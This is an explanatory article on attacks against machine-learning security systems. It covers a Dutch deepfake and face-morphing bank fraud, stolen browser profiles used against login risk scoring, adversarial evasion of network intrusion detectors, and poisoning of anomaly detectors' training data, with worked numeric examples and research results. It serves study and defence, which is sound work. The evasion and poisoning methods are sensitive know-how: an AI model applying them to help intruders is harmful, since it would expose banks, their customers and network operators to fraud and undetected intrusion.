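A Dutch case shows that automated identity checks can be deceived. Customers of the bank ABN AMRO can open an account in a phone app with a photo of their identity document and a selfie, which an automated system verifies, according to NL Times. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that a man from Amsterdam, whose case came to court in March 2026, opened 46 accounts in other people's names this way. Some of the identity documents came from people who had answered a fake advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their papers for "verification".

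Prosecutors said the defendant injected false biometric data into the system. Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* quotes them as saying that he used false videos as well as forged documents. The police said he either altered the faces in the document photos to resemble his own or copied the features from a document onto his own face.

The court postponed its verdict and ordered up to three months of further investigation into when and how the incriminating files had reached the defendant's phone. He said he had supplied pictures of himself for what he thought were AI promotional videos, and that someone else had misused them. Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* reports that he also claimed to have downloaded the files only after 28 September 2025.

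In June 2026 the court convicted him and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. According to the judgment, there were 47 accounts. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* quotes the judge's finding that he used manipulated photos with biometric features so that the system would assess them as correct. Criminals used the accounts for frauds in which callers pretend to be a bank's helpdesk, and some victims lost money.

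The judgment describes three ways of altering the pictures:

- He sent a selfie that blended his own face with the face on the document.
- He pasted a photo of the victim, taken from social media or an earlier data leak, onto the document.
- He put a blend of his own face and the victim's on the document itself.

Blending works because many matchers measure similarity by the angle between two faces' lists of numbers. The lists for two unrelated people are often nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0. If the threshold is a cosine of 0.5, the system accepts any two faces less than 60 degrees apart. A list halfway between two perpendicular ones is 45 degrees from each, with a cosine of about 0.71, so it matches both. In general, if the two original faces have a cosine of c, the halfway point has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. A blended photo won't produce a list exactly halfway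 between the two, but in this example it still matches both people if its list is less than 15 degrees from the halfway point.

The blended picture on the document is especially useful to a fraudster because, once the bank has accepted the forged document, his unaltered selfie can match it. The matcher may be measuring similarity correctly, but the error is in the picture it uses as proof of identity.

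ABN AMRO discovered the fraud through an account opened with a woman's passport and a man's selfie. The automated check had accepted the application, although a person comparing the two pictures could see at once that something was wrong. The bank began its investigation in May 2025 after what Security.NL calls an internal signal.

Both cases came to light partly through a blunder, so they probably overrepresent careless offenders. Neither gives a success rate, because the Spanish police have published the number of attempts but not of successes, and the Dutch court counted the accounts opened but not the applications that the bank refused. Investigators found that the Dutch defendant's phone contained a method for bypassing Jumio, a commercial identity-checking platform, but that doesn't establish that the method worked or that ABN AMRO used Jumio.

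The Dutch case does show when the threat emerged. In De Vree and Van Weyenberg (2024), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, a written exchange in the Dutch parliament, the finance minister answered questions about criminals who reportedly copied people's faces to empty their bank accounts. He replied in May that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank. A year later ABN AMRO was investigating its own case, though the man in that case opened new accounts rather than breaking into existing ones.

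### Stolen profiles and the login risk score

A login risk model asks for no face or voice, but it too relies on resemblance. It compares an attempt with the customer's habits, and one common method is to ask how much more often each observation occurs in real customers' logins than in thieves' logins. If the observations are independent, the model can multiply the ratios. These figures are invented:

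| Observation | Customers' logins | Password thieves' logins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar device | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Address in the home city | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Usual time of day | 50% | 25% | 2 |

A login that shows all three is 90 × 20 × 2 = 3,600 times as common among customers as among thieves. If thieves make 1% of all attempts, the chance that a thief made this one is about 0.0003%, and the system lets it through on the password alone.

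Criminals can buy the data that login-checking models rely on. In *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020), Campobasso and Allodi, of Eindhoven University of Technology, studied a Russian invitation-only market that sold profiles of individual victims. Malware on each victim's computer had collected their passwords, cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser) and browser fingerprint (details such as version, language and screen size that together distinguish one machine from another). The market also supplied software that reproduced the profile in the buyer's browser. Buyers paid more for victims in wealthier countries and for profiles with access to financial services.

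In such a market, someone who knows how to infect computers no longer has to commit the fraud, and the buyer doesn't need to understand how a risk model works. The buyer can also route the connection through the victim's city and log in at a normal hour.

If one thief in ten uses such a profile and shows all three familiar signs, the ratio in the example falls from 3,600 to about 3.6, and the chance that a familiar-looking login comes from a thief rises from 0.0003% to nearly 0.3%. That chance is still low, so the bank has to choose between letting these thieves in and asking almost every honest customer who logs in as usual for a second proof, which would remove the convenience it bought the model for.

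A customer's typing rhythm is harder to copy because a stolen profile may not include it, although malware that records keystrokes could record their timing too. A model can also check activity after login, such as an immediate transfer to a new account, but by then the thief already has access. Retraining the model on known fraud is slow because the bank often learns that a familiar-looking login was fraudulent only when the customer complains.

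A thief can bypass the login check by copying the cookie that proves to a website that a customer has already logged in. The thief may then be able to continue the session without a password or a second proof of identity. Google has developed Device Bound Session Credentials, which ties the session to a key stored on the customer's machine, so a copied cookie soon stops working elsewhere. This doesn't protect customers if the thief controls their computer remotely.

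An operation led by the FBI and the Dutch police closed Genesis Market, one large market for these profiles, in April 2023. The malware that collects the profiles can still supply other sellers.

### Random lights and trusted cameras

Defences against fake faces mostly try to make the attacker respond to something unpredictable or prove where the picture came from.

In a randomised light challenge, the phone's screen flashes a sequence of colours while the camera records the face. The system checks that the reflected colours change in the right order and fall on the nose, cheeks and eyes as they would on a three-dimensional face. With four colours and six flashes there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences, so a video recorded earlier has about one chance in 4,096 of showing the right reflections, if the system can read every colour reliably. Bright sunlight makes the colours harder to read,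 and reflections are fainter on dark skin, so a strict check may reject some honest users more often than others.

A live face swap is harder to detect than a recording because the attacker's own face receives the coloured light, and the swapping software may preserve that light when it replaces the features. The check then has to detect errors in the reflections or the delay that the software adds. A delay exposed the man in Murcia, but faster computers make delays shorter, and an ordinary customer's slow connection also delays the picture. His coloured bulbs also show why predictable optical checks are weak. Holograms always shine in the same way, so he could arrange the lights beforehand, whereas a random sequence would have required him to change them in time with the request.

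Asking the customer to turn their head or read out a random phrase defeats recordings, but a live face swap can reproduce the head turn and a good voice-cloning program can speak any phrase.

The other approach checks the source of the feed. A bank's app can ask the phone's operating system to confirm that neither the app nor the phone has been tampered with. It can also refuse software that imitates a camera, and look for signs of injection such as a frame rate or image noise that the phone's real camera would not produce. In the strongest version, the camera hardware cryptographically signs each recording so that the bank can detect any replacement.

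All of these checks except the last depend on software running on the attacker's own device, and the attacker can try to alter what that software reports. They are weaker in a web browser, which gives the bank less control over the device than its own app does. Requiring an app on a recent phone would improve security but exclude customers without such a phone. An attacker who can no longer inject a video may point a genuine camera at a screen instead, so the organisation needs both the liveness check and the source check. Developers can measure how well each one works if they test with injected feeds as well as masks and photos.

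Neither check would have exposed a forged document on its own. Many passports and identity cards contain a chip with a digitally signed copy of the portrait, which a phone can read by radio. A bank that compares the selfie with this portrait doesn't have to trust a photo of a printed page, and it would have rejected both of the Dutch defendant's methods that altered the document. His blended selfie would remain a threat if he could read the chip of a real document, but he couldn't do that from a photo sent by a prospective tenant. Some customers lack a document with a chip or a phone that can read it, and the bank has to prevent fraudsters from falsely claiming to be among them.

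A bank can also search for the same applicant under different names. The Dutch judge noted that the face shape, hairstyle and beard in the application photos corresponded to the defendant's, and that the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed. If two blends each lie halfway between his face and a different victim's, their templates have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, against about 0 for two strangers. Searching all customers would produce too many accidental matches. With 1,000,000 templates and a false match rate of 0.01%, each application would match about 100 innocent people. If the bank searches only the 5,000 most recent applications, it can expect one accidental match for every two new applicants, which staff could check by eye.

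## Hiding malicious traffic from learned detectors

An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed has to keep the detector's score below its threshold and still do what they came to do. Let x be the original traffic, x′ the altered traffic and c(x, x′) what the change costs the attacker in time, speed or money. The attacker's problem is to

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t, x′ ∈ V and x′ ∈ P

When an intruder alters malicious traffic to evade a detector, computers and network equipment must still accept it, and it must still achieve the intruder's purpose. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually require instead that the change be too small for a person to notice. Hardly anyone looks at individual packets, so an intruder can make large changes as long as the traffic still works.

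### A detector with two features

Network detectors commonly judge flows. A flow is the series of packets that two machines exchange in one connection. Suppose a detector describes each flow by two numbers between 0 and 1: a, how unusual the other machine's replies are, and b, how fast the intruder's machine sends data. It calculates

s = 0.5a + 0.5b

and raises an alarm if s reaches 0.6. A flow with a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 scores 0.80, so the detector flags it. The intruder can't choose the replies, so a stays at 0.9 and b has to fall below 0.3.

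An intruder copying files out of the network can send them more slowly and lose only time. At b = 0.2 the flow scores 0.55 and passes. A flood meant to overwhelm a server, however, depends on speed. If it stops working below b = 0.5, the lowest score it can reach while still working is 0.70, and the detector catches it.

A change can also affect a feature the attacker meant to leave alone. Slower sending might make the server's replies look more unusual and raise *a* to 1.0, which would bring the slowed file copy's score back up to the threshold.

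| Flow | a | b | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | Yes |
| File copy, slowed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | No |
| Flood at its slowest useful speed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | Yes |
| File copy, slowed, with stranger replies | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Yes |

To work out that b had to fall below 0.3, the intruder needed to know both weights and the threshold. An intruder can't read a neural network's rule off its weights this way, but with a copy of the network can calculate its gradient, which shows how much a small change in each feature would raise or lower the score. Most attack methods in the research literature use the gradient to choose which changes to make.

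### Altering a table and altering packets

Many detectors score a summary of each connection rather than its individual packets. A program called a flow exporter groups the connection's packets and calculates features such as duration, packet count and byte count. Software then rescales these features, and the model scores the resulting row of numbers. A researcher with a dataset can edit the row, which the literature calls a feature-space attack. An intruder can normally change only the packets (a problem-space attack) and has to accept whatever features the exporter calculates from them.

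Editing a flow's row in a feature table can create combinations of values that no real traffic could produce. For example, a flow of 100 packets that lasts 10 seconds has a rate of 10 packets a second. A researcher can double the duration in the table and leave the packet count and rate unchanged, but no real flow could have those three values. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts common features by how much control an outside attacker has over them.

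| Attacker's control | Features |
|---|---|
| Can change directly | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Can change only as a consequence | Total packets, total bytes, packets per second |
| Can't change | Packets and bytes coming back, protocol, port numbers |

The sorting is a little strict, since an attacker can usually choose the port number on their own side.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe further limits. Some features are flags that can only be 0 or 1, and some protocol numbers don't correspond to any protocol. An attacker can't make a flow last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. If a packet's header gives a false length, the receiving machine throws the packet away, and rewriting the contents of a packet that attacks a database will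 probably ruin the attack. An attacker who knows which row of numbers would pass therefore still has to find packets that produce it, and there may be none.

Feature-space tests are still informative, but they are better evidence that a model is robust than that it is vulnerable. If no change of a given size to the row can fool the model, no real traffic within those limits can fool it either. However, an altered row that does fool the model may describe traffic that could never exist.

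### What recent experiments measured

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked which type of model holds up best. They used 1,231,411 flows from a 2023 dataset of traffic between internet-connected devices, in which each flow is either harmless or one of 11 kinds of attack. They trained three models and tested them on a fifth of the flows:

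- a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "did the flow last longer than 3 seconds?"
- an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences
- a network they call convolutional, although their description is of six fully connected layers

The researchers had full knowledge of the two neural networks. A forest has no gradient to follow, so they tested it on the inputs they had made to attack the convolutional network. The table shows the share of flows each model classified correctly. A change of 0.01 means that a feature moved by at most a hundredth of its standard deviation.

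| Model | No change | 0.01, one step | 0.01, 40 steps | 0.1, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| "Convolutional" network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |

Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's collapse to its sharp cut-offs. If a tree splits flows at 3 seconds, a flow of 3.001 seconds needs only a tiny change to fall on the other side. About 27% of the test flows were harmless, so a model that labelled every flow harmless would have done as well as the forest did under attack.

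These figures overstate what an intruder could achieve. The researchers altered every flow in the test set, including the harmless ones, which an intruder has no reason to disguise. They also counted any wrong label as an error, even when a port scan was labelled as another kind of scan and would still have raised an alarm. They concede that the altered samples would be broken packets. The features also include each flow's identifier and timestamp. In a laboratory dataset, where researchers often run each attack in its own time slot, a forest could score nearly 100% by learning when each attack ran, and a slight change to the timestamp would then defeat it.

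Raj and colleagues recommend their "convolutional" network for real use, but a larger comparison doesn't support a general preference for neural networks. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used 6,338,509 flows, about 82% of them harmless, and altered only the malicious ones. She used eight attack methods to alter them against one neural network, the surrogate, then tested whether the altered flows also fooled fourteen other models.

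On a test set that mixed ordinary and altered attacks, the average detection rate fell from 87% to 67%. The random forest's rate fell from 97% to 65%, but that of LightGBM, which also builds many decision trees, fell only from 98% to 87%. Combined with the numbers of flows in the test set, these rates put the share of altered attacks detected at about 30% for the forest and 75% for LightGBM. Two tree-based models can therefore differ more than a tree-based model and a neural network.

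The attack method also mattered. Three gradient-based methods had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the models, while others rarely transferred. The paper gives the average success rate against undefended models as 41% in its abstract and 56% in the main text, and the detection rates are consistent with 56%. Like Raj and colleagues, Alatawi edited rows of features, and she says her results don't show whether an attacker could make the changes in real packets.

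Debicha and colleagues came closer to a real attack. They changed only the three features an attacker controls directly, adjusted the features that depend on them to match, and kept all values within realistic limits. They split each of two datasets of traffic from connected devices in half, training the defender's models on one half and the attacker's substitute model on the other. The attacker never queried the defender's detector.

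Detection still fell steeply. XGBoost, one of the four model types, caught every distributed flood in one dataset before the traffic was altered and 14% afterwards. In the other dataset, its detection rate fell from 96% to 38%. For backdoor traffic, which an intruder uses to keep secret access to a machine, the rates of all four models fell from over 90% to under 10%. Many flows evaded detection after a single small adjustment, most often to their duration, which changed by about a second or less on average.

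An extra second makes little difference to a long connection, but it would cut the sending rate of a flow that lasted 0.1 seconds by a factor of eleven. A flood might still work if the attacker opened more connections to compensate, because the detector judges each flow separately while the server has to handle all of them together. Debicha and colleagues kept to the rules of the protocols to preserve the attacks' effect, but they measured evasion on flow records. Sending the altered traffic to a real server would be a stronger test of whether the attacks still work.

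The attacker's half of the data also came from the same laboratory networks as the defender's. Debicha and colleagues assume that an outsider could use public information to build a network similar to a company's, but such a copy would probably resemble the original less closely than two halves of one dataset resemble each other.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) tried to remove this advantage in another black-box study, *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*. They argue that normally only administrators know how a detector works, and that attackers who query it repeatedly are likely to be noticed. Their attack instead infers which features matter from indirect signs, and they report that it evades detection with little interaction. elShehaby and Matrawy list these signs as response times, processor load and lost packets, but point out that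 all of them also vary with traffic volume and hardware. They add that the attacker needs long access to the network, which gives the defender more time to notice. Outsiders also usually can't see a machine's processor load, though they can time its replies.

### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy make the fullest case against treating such results as a practical threat. Their paper is a draft on which they have invited comments. They reviewed work published since 2022, when earlier surveys had already complained of unrealistic assumptions, and concluded that most of it still assumes too much.

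Attackers would have to know which features the detector uses and how it rescales them. Many attacks described as black-box assume this knowledge, and elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such attacks should not be called black-box. Attackers can guess at common features, since most detectors probably measure duration and size, but they may guess wrong. Buying the same commercial product is of limited help because organisations configure it differently.

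Attackers also need feedback. An impostor can see whether a face login worked, but an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the organisation's staff. Some studies therefore assume that the attacker controls the detection system and can watch its output. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that someone with that much access could try changes until one worked, without any mathematics, and that the organisation's problem would then be the attacker's access rather than its model.

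Evidence about real attackers supports the same conclusion. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by university and industry researchers that elShehaby and Matrawy cite, identified no real attacker who had used gradients and found that attackers had relied on simpler tricks. Its lead author, Giovanni Apruzzese, had earlier worked with other colleagues on *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which offers a way to check a study's assumptions about attackers. It describes an attacker by five kinds of power: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, the ability to observe its decisions, and the ability to alter the features themselves rather than only the traffic. White-box studies assume an attacker with nearly all five, while an outsider with one infected machine has little of any.

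The new part of elShehaby and Matrawy's argument concerns retraining. In the two-feature example, suppose the organisation retrains its detector and the score becomes 0.6a + 0.4b. The slowed file copy that scored 0.55 now scores 0.62 and sets off the alarm. An attacker who knew the new weights could avoid detection by slowing the copy until b fell below 0.15, but one who relied on the old weights would be caught.

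They tested this on three days of a 2018 dataset, with three types of model retrained daily on a mixture of old and new traffic. To test retraining against the hardest case, they assumed an attacker who knew everything about the model and could edit the features directly. The table shows the share of altered attacks each model detected, as a range over three attack methods.

| Model | Unaltered attacks | Attacker's knowledge up to date | One day old | Two days old |
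|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1–51.3% | 88.0–89.6% | 86.1–89.6% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0–99.5% | 96.9–99.9% | 98.2–99.7% |

One day's retraining made the attacks much less effective, although the retraining data contained no altered flows. The fully connected network still missed 10% to 14% of the altered attacks, whereas it had missed practically none before they were altered. Against two of the three methods, it did slightly worse on the second day than on the first.

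The convolutional network's detection rate barely fell even when the attacker's knowledge was up to date. Its overall accuracy fell to 58% against one method, but mostly because the researchers had also altered the harmless flows, which an intruder can't normally do, and the network flagged about three in four of them.

The gain from retraining may also be smaller on a real network. The dataset's makers staged different attacks on different days, so each day's retraining may have changed the models more than it would with ordinary traffic. Alatawi's results are another reason for caution, because her altered flows often fooled models of different types. She trained all her models on the same flows, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy's models received new ones each day, so how long an attacker's knowledge stays useful may depend on how stable the network's traffic is. The pair acknowledge that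 retraining can leave old weaknesses in place or create new ones. It can also let an attacker corrupt the data the model learns from.

elShehaby and Matrawy don't claim that evasion is harmless. They identify three routes that might work in practice: changing traffic blindly, inferring the detector's behaviour from side effects such as response times, and training a substitute on similar data. They consider blind changes the most practical, because an attacker needs no knowledge of the model and retraining probably doesn't help against them. In a 2024 study by Apruzzese and colleagues that they discuss, an attacker on an infected machine simply adds random padding to packets. The results are inconsistent, and padding can even make an attack easier to detect.

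Much of the dispute therefore depends on which attacks are meant. There is good evidence that criminals don't use gradients, but an organisation loses just as much if a change made without knowledge of the model gets past its detector. The argument that attackers get little feedback is also weaker for systems that block traffic automatically, since an attacker can see whether a connection went through.

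### Older attacks that imitate normal activity

Attackers could evade anomaly detectors long before researchers used gradient-based attacks against them. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (David Wagner and Paolo Soto, 2002) examined detectors that learn which sequences of requests a program normally makes to its operating system. It showed how an intruder could carry out an attack using a sequence the detector classifies as normal, for instance by inserting requests that have no effect between the ones the attack needs.

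*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), by Prahlad Fogla and colleagues, describes a way to evade PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. An attacker can encode a malicious packet and pad it so that its mix of bytes resembles normal traffic. A small piece of code in the packet restores the original on arrival.

These studies weaken the claim that disguising an attack will usually break it. In both, the attacker can add harmless material around the part that does the damage, so P is a large set. The attacker needs to know what normal activity looks like on the target, but an intruder who already controls a machine there can watch its traffic. The studies don't show that modern detectors are as easy to evade, since PAYL used much simpler statistics than current models do, and a detector that examines many linked features leaves less room for padding.

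The NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2027 gives another reason to expect more blind attempts. The NCSC judged it highly likely that skilled attackers would keep experimenting with automating parts of their attacks, including rapid changes to malware and infrastructure to evade detection. That forecast covers every kind of detection, and changing malware quickly works best against signatures. The NCSC doesn't predict that attackers will study defenders' models.

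Automation makes variants easier to produce, but every failure can still raise an alarm. If one blind variant in ten gets past a detector, the attacker sets off nine alarms on average before the first success. The attacker is more likely to go unnoticed if analysts already have many alerts to check. At a company that receives 1,090 alerts a day, most of them false, analysts might not connect nine more in time, especially if the attacker spreads them over a fortnight and several machines.

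### Training on altered traffic and combining models

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. In mathematical form, they look for parameters θ that

minimise the average of [max L(f(x + δ), y), over changes δ no larger than ε]

Here y is the correct label, L is large when the model gets the label wrong, and ε limits the size of the change. The inner step finds the most damaging change to each training example, and the outer step adjusts the model so that even this change does little harm. The developers then repeat both steps with the adjusted model.

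In the two-feature example, the developers would add the slowed file copy (0.9, 0.2) to the training data with the label "malicious". Retraining might change the score to 0.6a + 0.4b, which would flag the file copy. But a harmless flow with a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, which used to score 0.525, would now score 0.61 and cause a false alarm.

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. The slowed file copy scores 0.55 on the original detector. It scores 0.69 on a second model that calculates 0.7a + 0.3b, and the average of 0.62 raises an alarm. If the second model calculates 0.3a + 0.7b instead, the copy scores 0.41 on it, and the average of 0.48 raises no alarm. An ensemble helps only if some of its models rely on features that the attacker can't change.

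Alatawi tested both defences and their combination against the eight attack methods.

| Defence | Share of altered attacks that passed as normal |
|---|---|
| None, average of the models | 56% |
| Ensembles of ordinary models | 52–60% |
| Adversarial training of single models | 25% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 3% |

Ordinary ensembles did no better overall than single models. They let through only 9% and 13% of the altered flows from some methods, but 95% and 98% from the two most common gradient methods. Adversarial training cut the figures for those gradient methods to 3% and 5%, but let through 39% from the method where ordinary ensembles had let through 9%. Combining ensembles with adversarial training stopped all the altered flows from seven methods and let through 27% from the eighth, which estimates the gradient from a model's scores.

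The 3% is probably optimistic, because Alatawi trained the defended models on examples from the same eight methods and the same surrogate that she used to test them. A further classifier identified with 97% accuracy which method had altered a flow, so the methods evidently left recognisable marks. The detectors may have learned those marks, much as the voice countermeasures had learned the faults of particular speech software. Some altered rows may also have been easy to spot because no real traffic could have produced them. An attacker who used a different method, or added harmless padding, might succeed much more often.

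These defences also have drawbacks. elShehaby and Matrawy say that adversarial training greatly increases training time and often reduces accuracy, and that checks placed before or after the model slow the system down and need expert maintenance. They argue that unrealistic attack research leads organisations to spend resources on protection they may not need.

### Detecting manipulated traffic

A defender can leave the detector unchanged and put a second model in front of it to look for signs of manipulation. Debicha and colleagues built such a model from 13 small detectors, each trained on ordinary and altered examples of a single feature. It combines their verdicts, giving more weight to the detectors that were more reliable in tests. The table shows the average detection rate for altered attacks, using the better of their two ways of combining verdicts.

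| Defender's model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 74% |

The filter caught a useful share of the altered attacks, but that share was below 80% for most combinations of attacker's and defender's models. Debicha and colleagues say that the filter preserves the original detector's performance on ordinary traffic because it leaves that detector unchanged. But the filter can also make errors. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless events at a company with 1,000,000 events a day, it would add about 1,000 false alerts a day and nearly double the alert queue.

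Designers can also remove features that are easy for attackers to change. elShehaby and Matrawy describe their own scoring method, which selects features by how hard they are to alter in real packets. If the example detector ignored b and used only a, the file copy would score 0.9 however slowly it ran. But a harmless flow with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 would score 0.8 instead of 0.45, because b also helped to separate harmless traffic from malicious.

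### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) is about this conflict. He warns that hardening a model can reduce its accuracy on ordinary activity, and that hardening it against one kind of attack can leave it more exposed to another. Alatawi's results fit the second warning, since adversarial training and ordinary ensembles each worked well against attacks that the other handled poorly.

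How much accuracy an organisation should give up to harden a detector depends on the share of attacks, e, that are altered to deceive it. Suppose an ordinary detector catches 90% of unaltered attacks and 10% of altered ones, while a hardened version catches 85% and 70%. The ordinary detector then catches 0.90 − 0.80e of all attacks and the hardened one 0.85 − 0.15e, so the hardened version catches more once e exceeds about 8%.

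False alarms can outweigh that gain. If hardening raised the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the same company would have about 1,000 more false alerts to review each day. Unless it hired about ten more analysts, its staff would leave more alerts unread, including some for the extra attacks the hardened model caught.

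## Corrupting the data a model learns from

An intruder who evades a detector has to disguise every attack. Poisoning the detector's training data may remove that need, but it usually takes longer, and the attacker first needs a way to influence the data.

### How outside data reaches training

Attackers rarely need permission to edit stored data to corrupt what a model learns from. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) assumes an attacker who can add new records to a detector's training data but can't change or delete old ones. Anyone who can send traffic to a network can do this if the detector learns from the traffic it sees.

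| Route | How an attacker uses it | Models at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | Sends connections or logins that the model accepts as normal | Anomaly detectors, login risk models, face templates |
| Analysts' labels | Provokes alerts that analysts will dismiss | Classifiers that retrain on closed alerts |
| Shared training | Joins the group or infects a member's machines | Detectors that several organisations train together |
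| Public datasets | Adds or replaces files | Malware classifiers, face matchers |
| Suppliers' models | Works for the supplier or breaks into its systems | Every product built on the model |

An attacker can corrupt the training data through analysts' labels even if the analysts make no mistakes. Suppose a classifier has been trained on 20 alerts about a rarely used file-transfer program, and analysts confirmed 10 of them as attacks, so it estimates a 50% chance that the next such alert is an attack. An intruder then uses the program 90 times for harmless copies. The analysts correctly label all 90 alerts as false alarms, and the estimate falls to 10/110, or 9%. When the intruder later uses the program to steal files, the alert gets a much lower score.

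Public datasets can change after publication. Developers often distribute a large image collection as a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) points out that someone who buys an expired domain on such a list can put different pictures at the old addresses.

A company that adapts a supplier's pretrained model also inherits whatever that model learned from the supplier's data. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) note in *From Detection to Correction* that many face recognition developers rent computing from outside cloud services because training is so demanding, which gives an attacker another place to interfere. They add that the person who assembles a dataset may be the attacker.

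### Moving the centre of normal

The simplest anomaly detector that relearns its baseline stores one point, the centre c, which represents average activity. It accepts a new point x if x lies within a radius r of the centre and raises an alarm otherwise. After accepting a point, it moves the centre a small part of the way towards it:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

A larger n makes the detector adapt more slowly. With n = 1,000, each accepted point moves the centre by a thousandth of the distance between them.

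Suppose r = 1, n = 1,000 and the centre starts at 0. The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack at 3, which it would currently flag. The attacker first sends a harmless point at 1, right on the boundary, which moves the centre to 0.001 and the boundary to 1.001. The attacker sends the next point at 1.001, and the centre moves to 0.002. Each boundary point moves the centre by r/n without raising an alarm. After 2,000 points the centre is at 2 and the boundary is at 3, so the detector accepts the attack.

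A detector can resist this better if it gives all past points equal weight. It then moves the centre by 1/n of the gap for the first new point, 1/(n + 1) for the next, and so on, because each point is a smaller share of a growing history. After i boundary points the shift is about

r ln(1 + i/n)

so the attacker needs n(e^(D/r) − 1) points to move the centre by a distance D.

| Shift of the centre | Points needed, fixed n | Points needed, all history kept |
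|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 650 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,100 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,400 |

For small shifts, the two versions are about equally hard to poison. For large shifts, the version that keeps all its data is far harder to poison, but it also adapts slowly to legitimate change. Once it has seen 100,000 points, each new point moves the centre by only a hundred-thousandth of the distance between them. A company whose employees all started working from home would get false alarms for a long time.

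Kloft and Laskov proved that boundary points are the attacker's best choice in both versions. They also tested other ways of limiting the detector's memory. Discarding the oldest point or a random one gives an attacker the same steady progress as a fixed n. Discarding the stored point closest to the new one preserves variety, but the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and it moved faster when the data had many features.

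### How much of the traffic the attacker controls

The 2,000-point calculation assumes that the detector sees nothing but the attacker's points. Honest traffic pulls the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of all points and the centre has already moved a distance D. Each attacking point pushes it on by r/n, while honest points, which still cluster around the old centre, pull it back by D/n on average. The two balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, so the centre can't be expected to move further than

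D = rν / (1 − ν)

however long the attacker continues.

| Attacker's share of traffic | Furthest expected shift (r = 1) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | 2 |

An attacker who needs a shift of 2 would therefore have to supply two-thirds of the traffic.

This ceiling depends on the detector continuing to learn from honest traffic. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the boundary, and the detector flags them and stops learning from them. The attacker's share of the accepted points then grows, and the centre moves faster. Because these false alarms can reveal the attack, Kloft and Laskov add a rule that suspends learning and restores an earlier version of the detector if the false alarm rate passes a limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who controls 5% of traffic, the ceiling rises only from 0.053 to 0.058.

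They tested the theory on 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack on such servers. They altered the attacks so that only the harmful content distinguished them from ordinary requests. All 20 lay just outside the boundary, by 6% to 18% of the radius. According to the formula, an attacker would need to supply 5.5% to 15% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one attack the formula gave 15.2%, and in a simulation, poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

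Producing 15% of all requests to a busy public website may cost an attacker more than the break-in is worth. The protection is much weaker if an organisation keeps a separate baseline for each computer or employee, as some do to catch small deviations. An intruder who has taken over a computer can produce most of its traffic, so ν may be close to 1 and the ceiling disappears. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state at all times. A real attacker might misjudge the boundary and set off alarms.

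### The boiling frog on a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel had already tested poisoning on a detector that learned from the traffic of a whole network. Their 2008 paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, used data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector measured traffic volume on every link at five-minute intervals and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of measurements. One such pattern is the daily rise and fall of traffic. The detector raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from these patterns, and it relearned them from each week's data.

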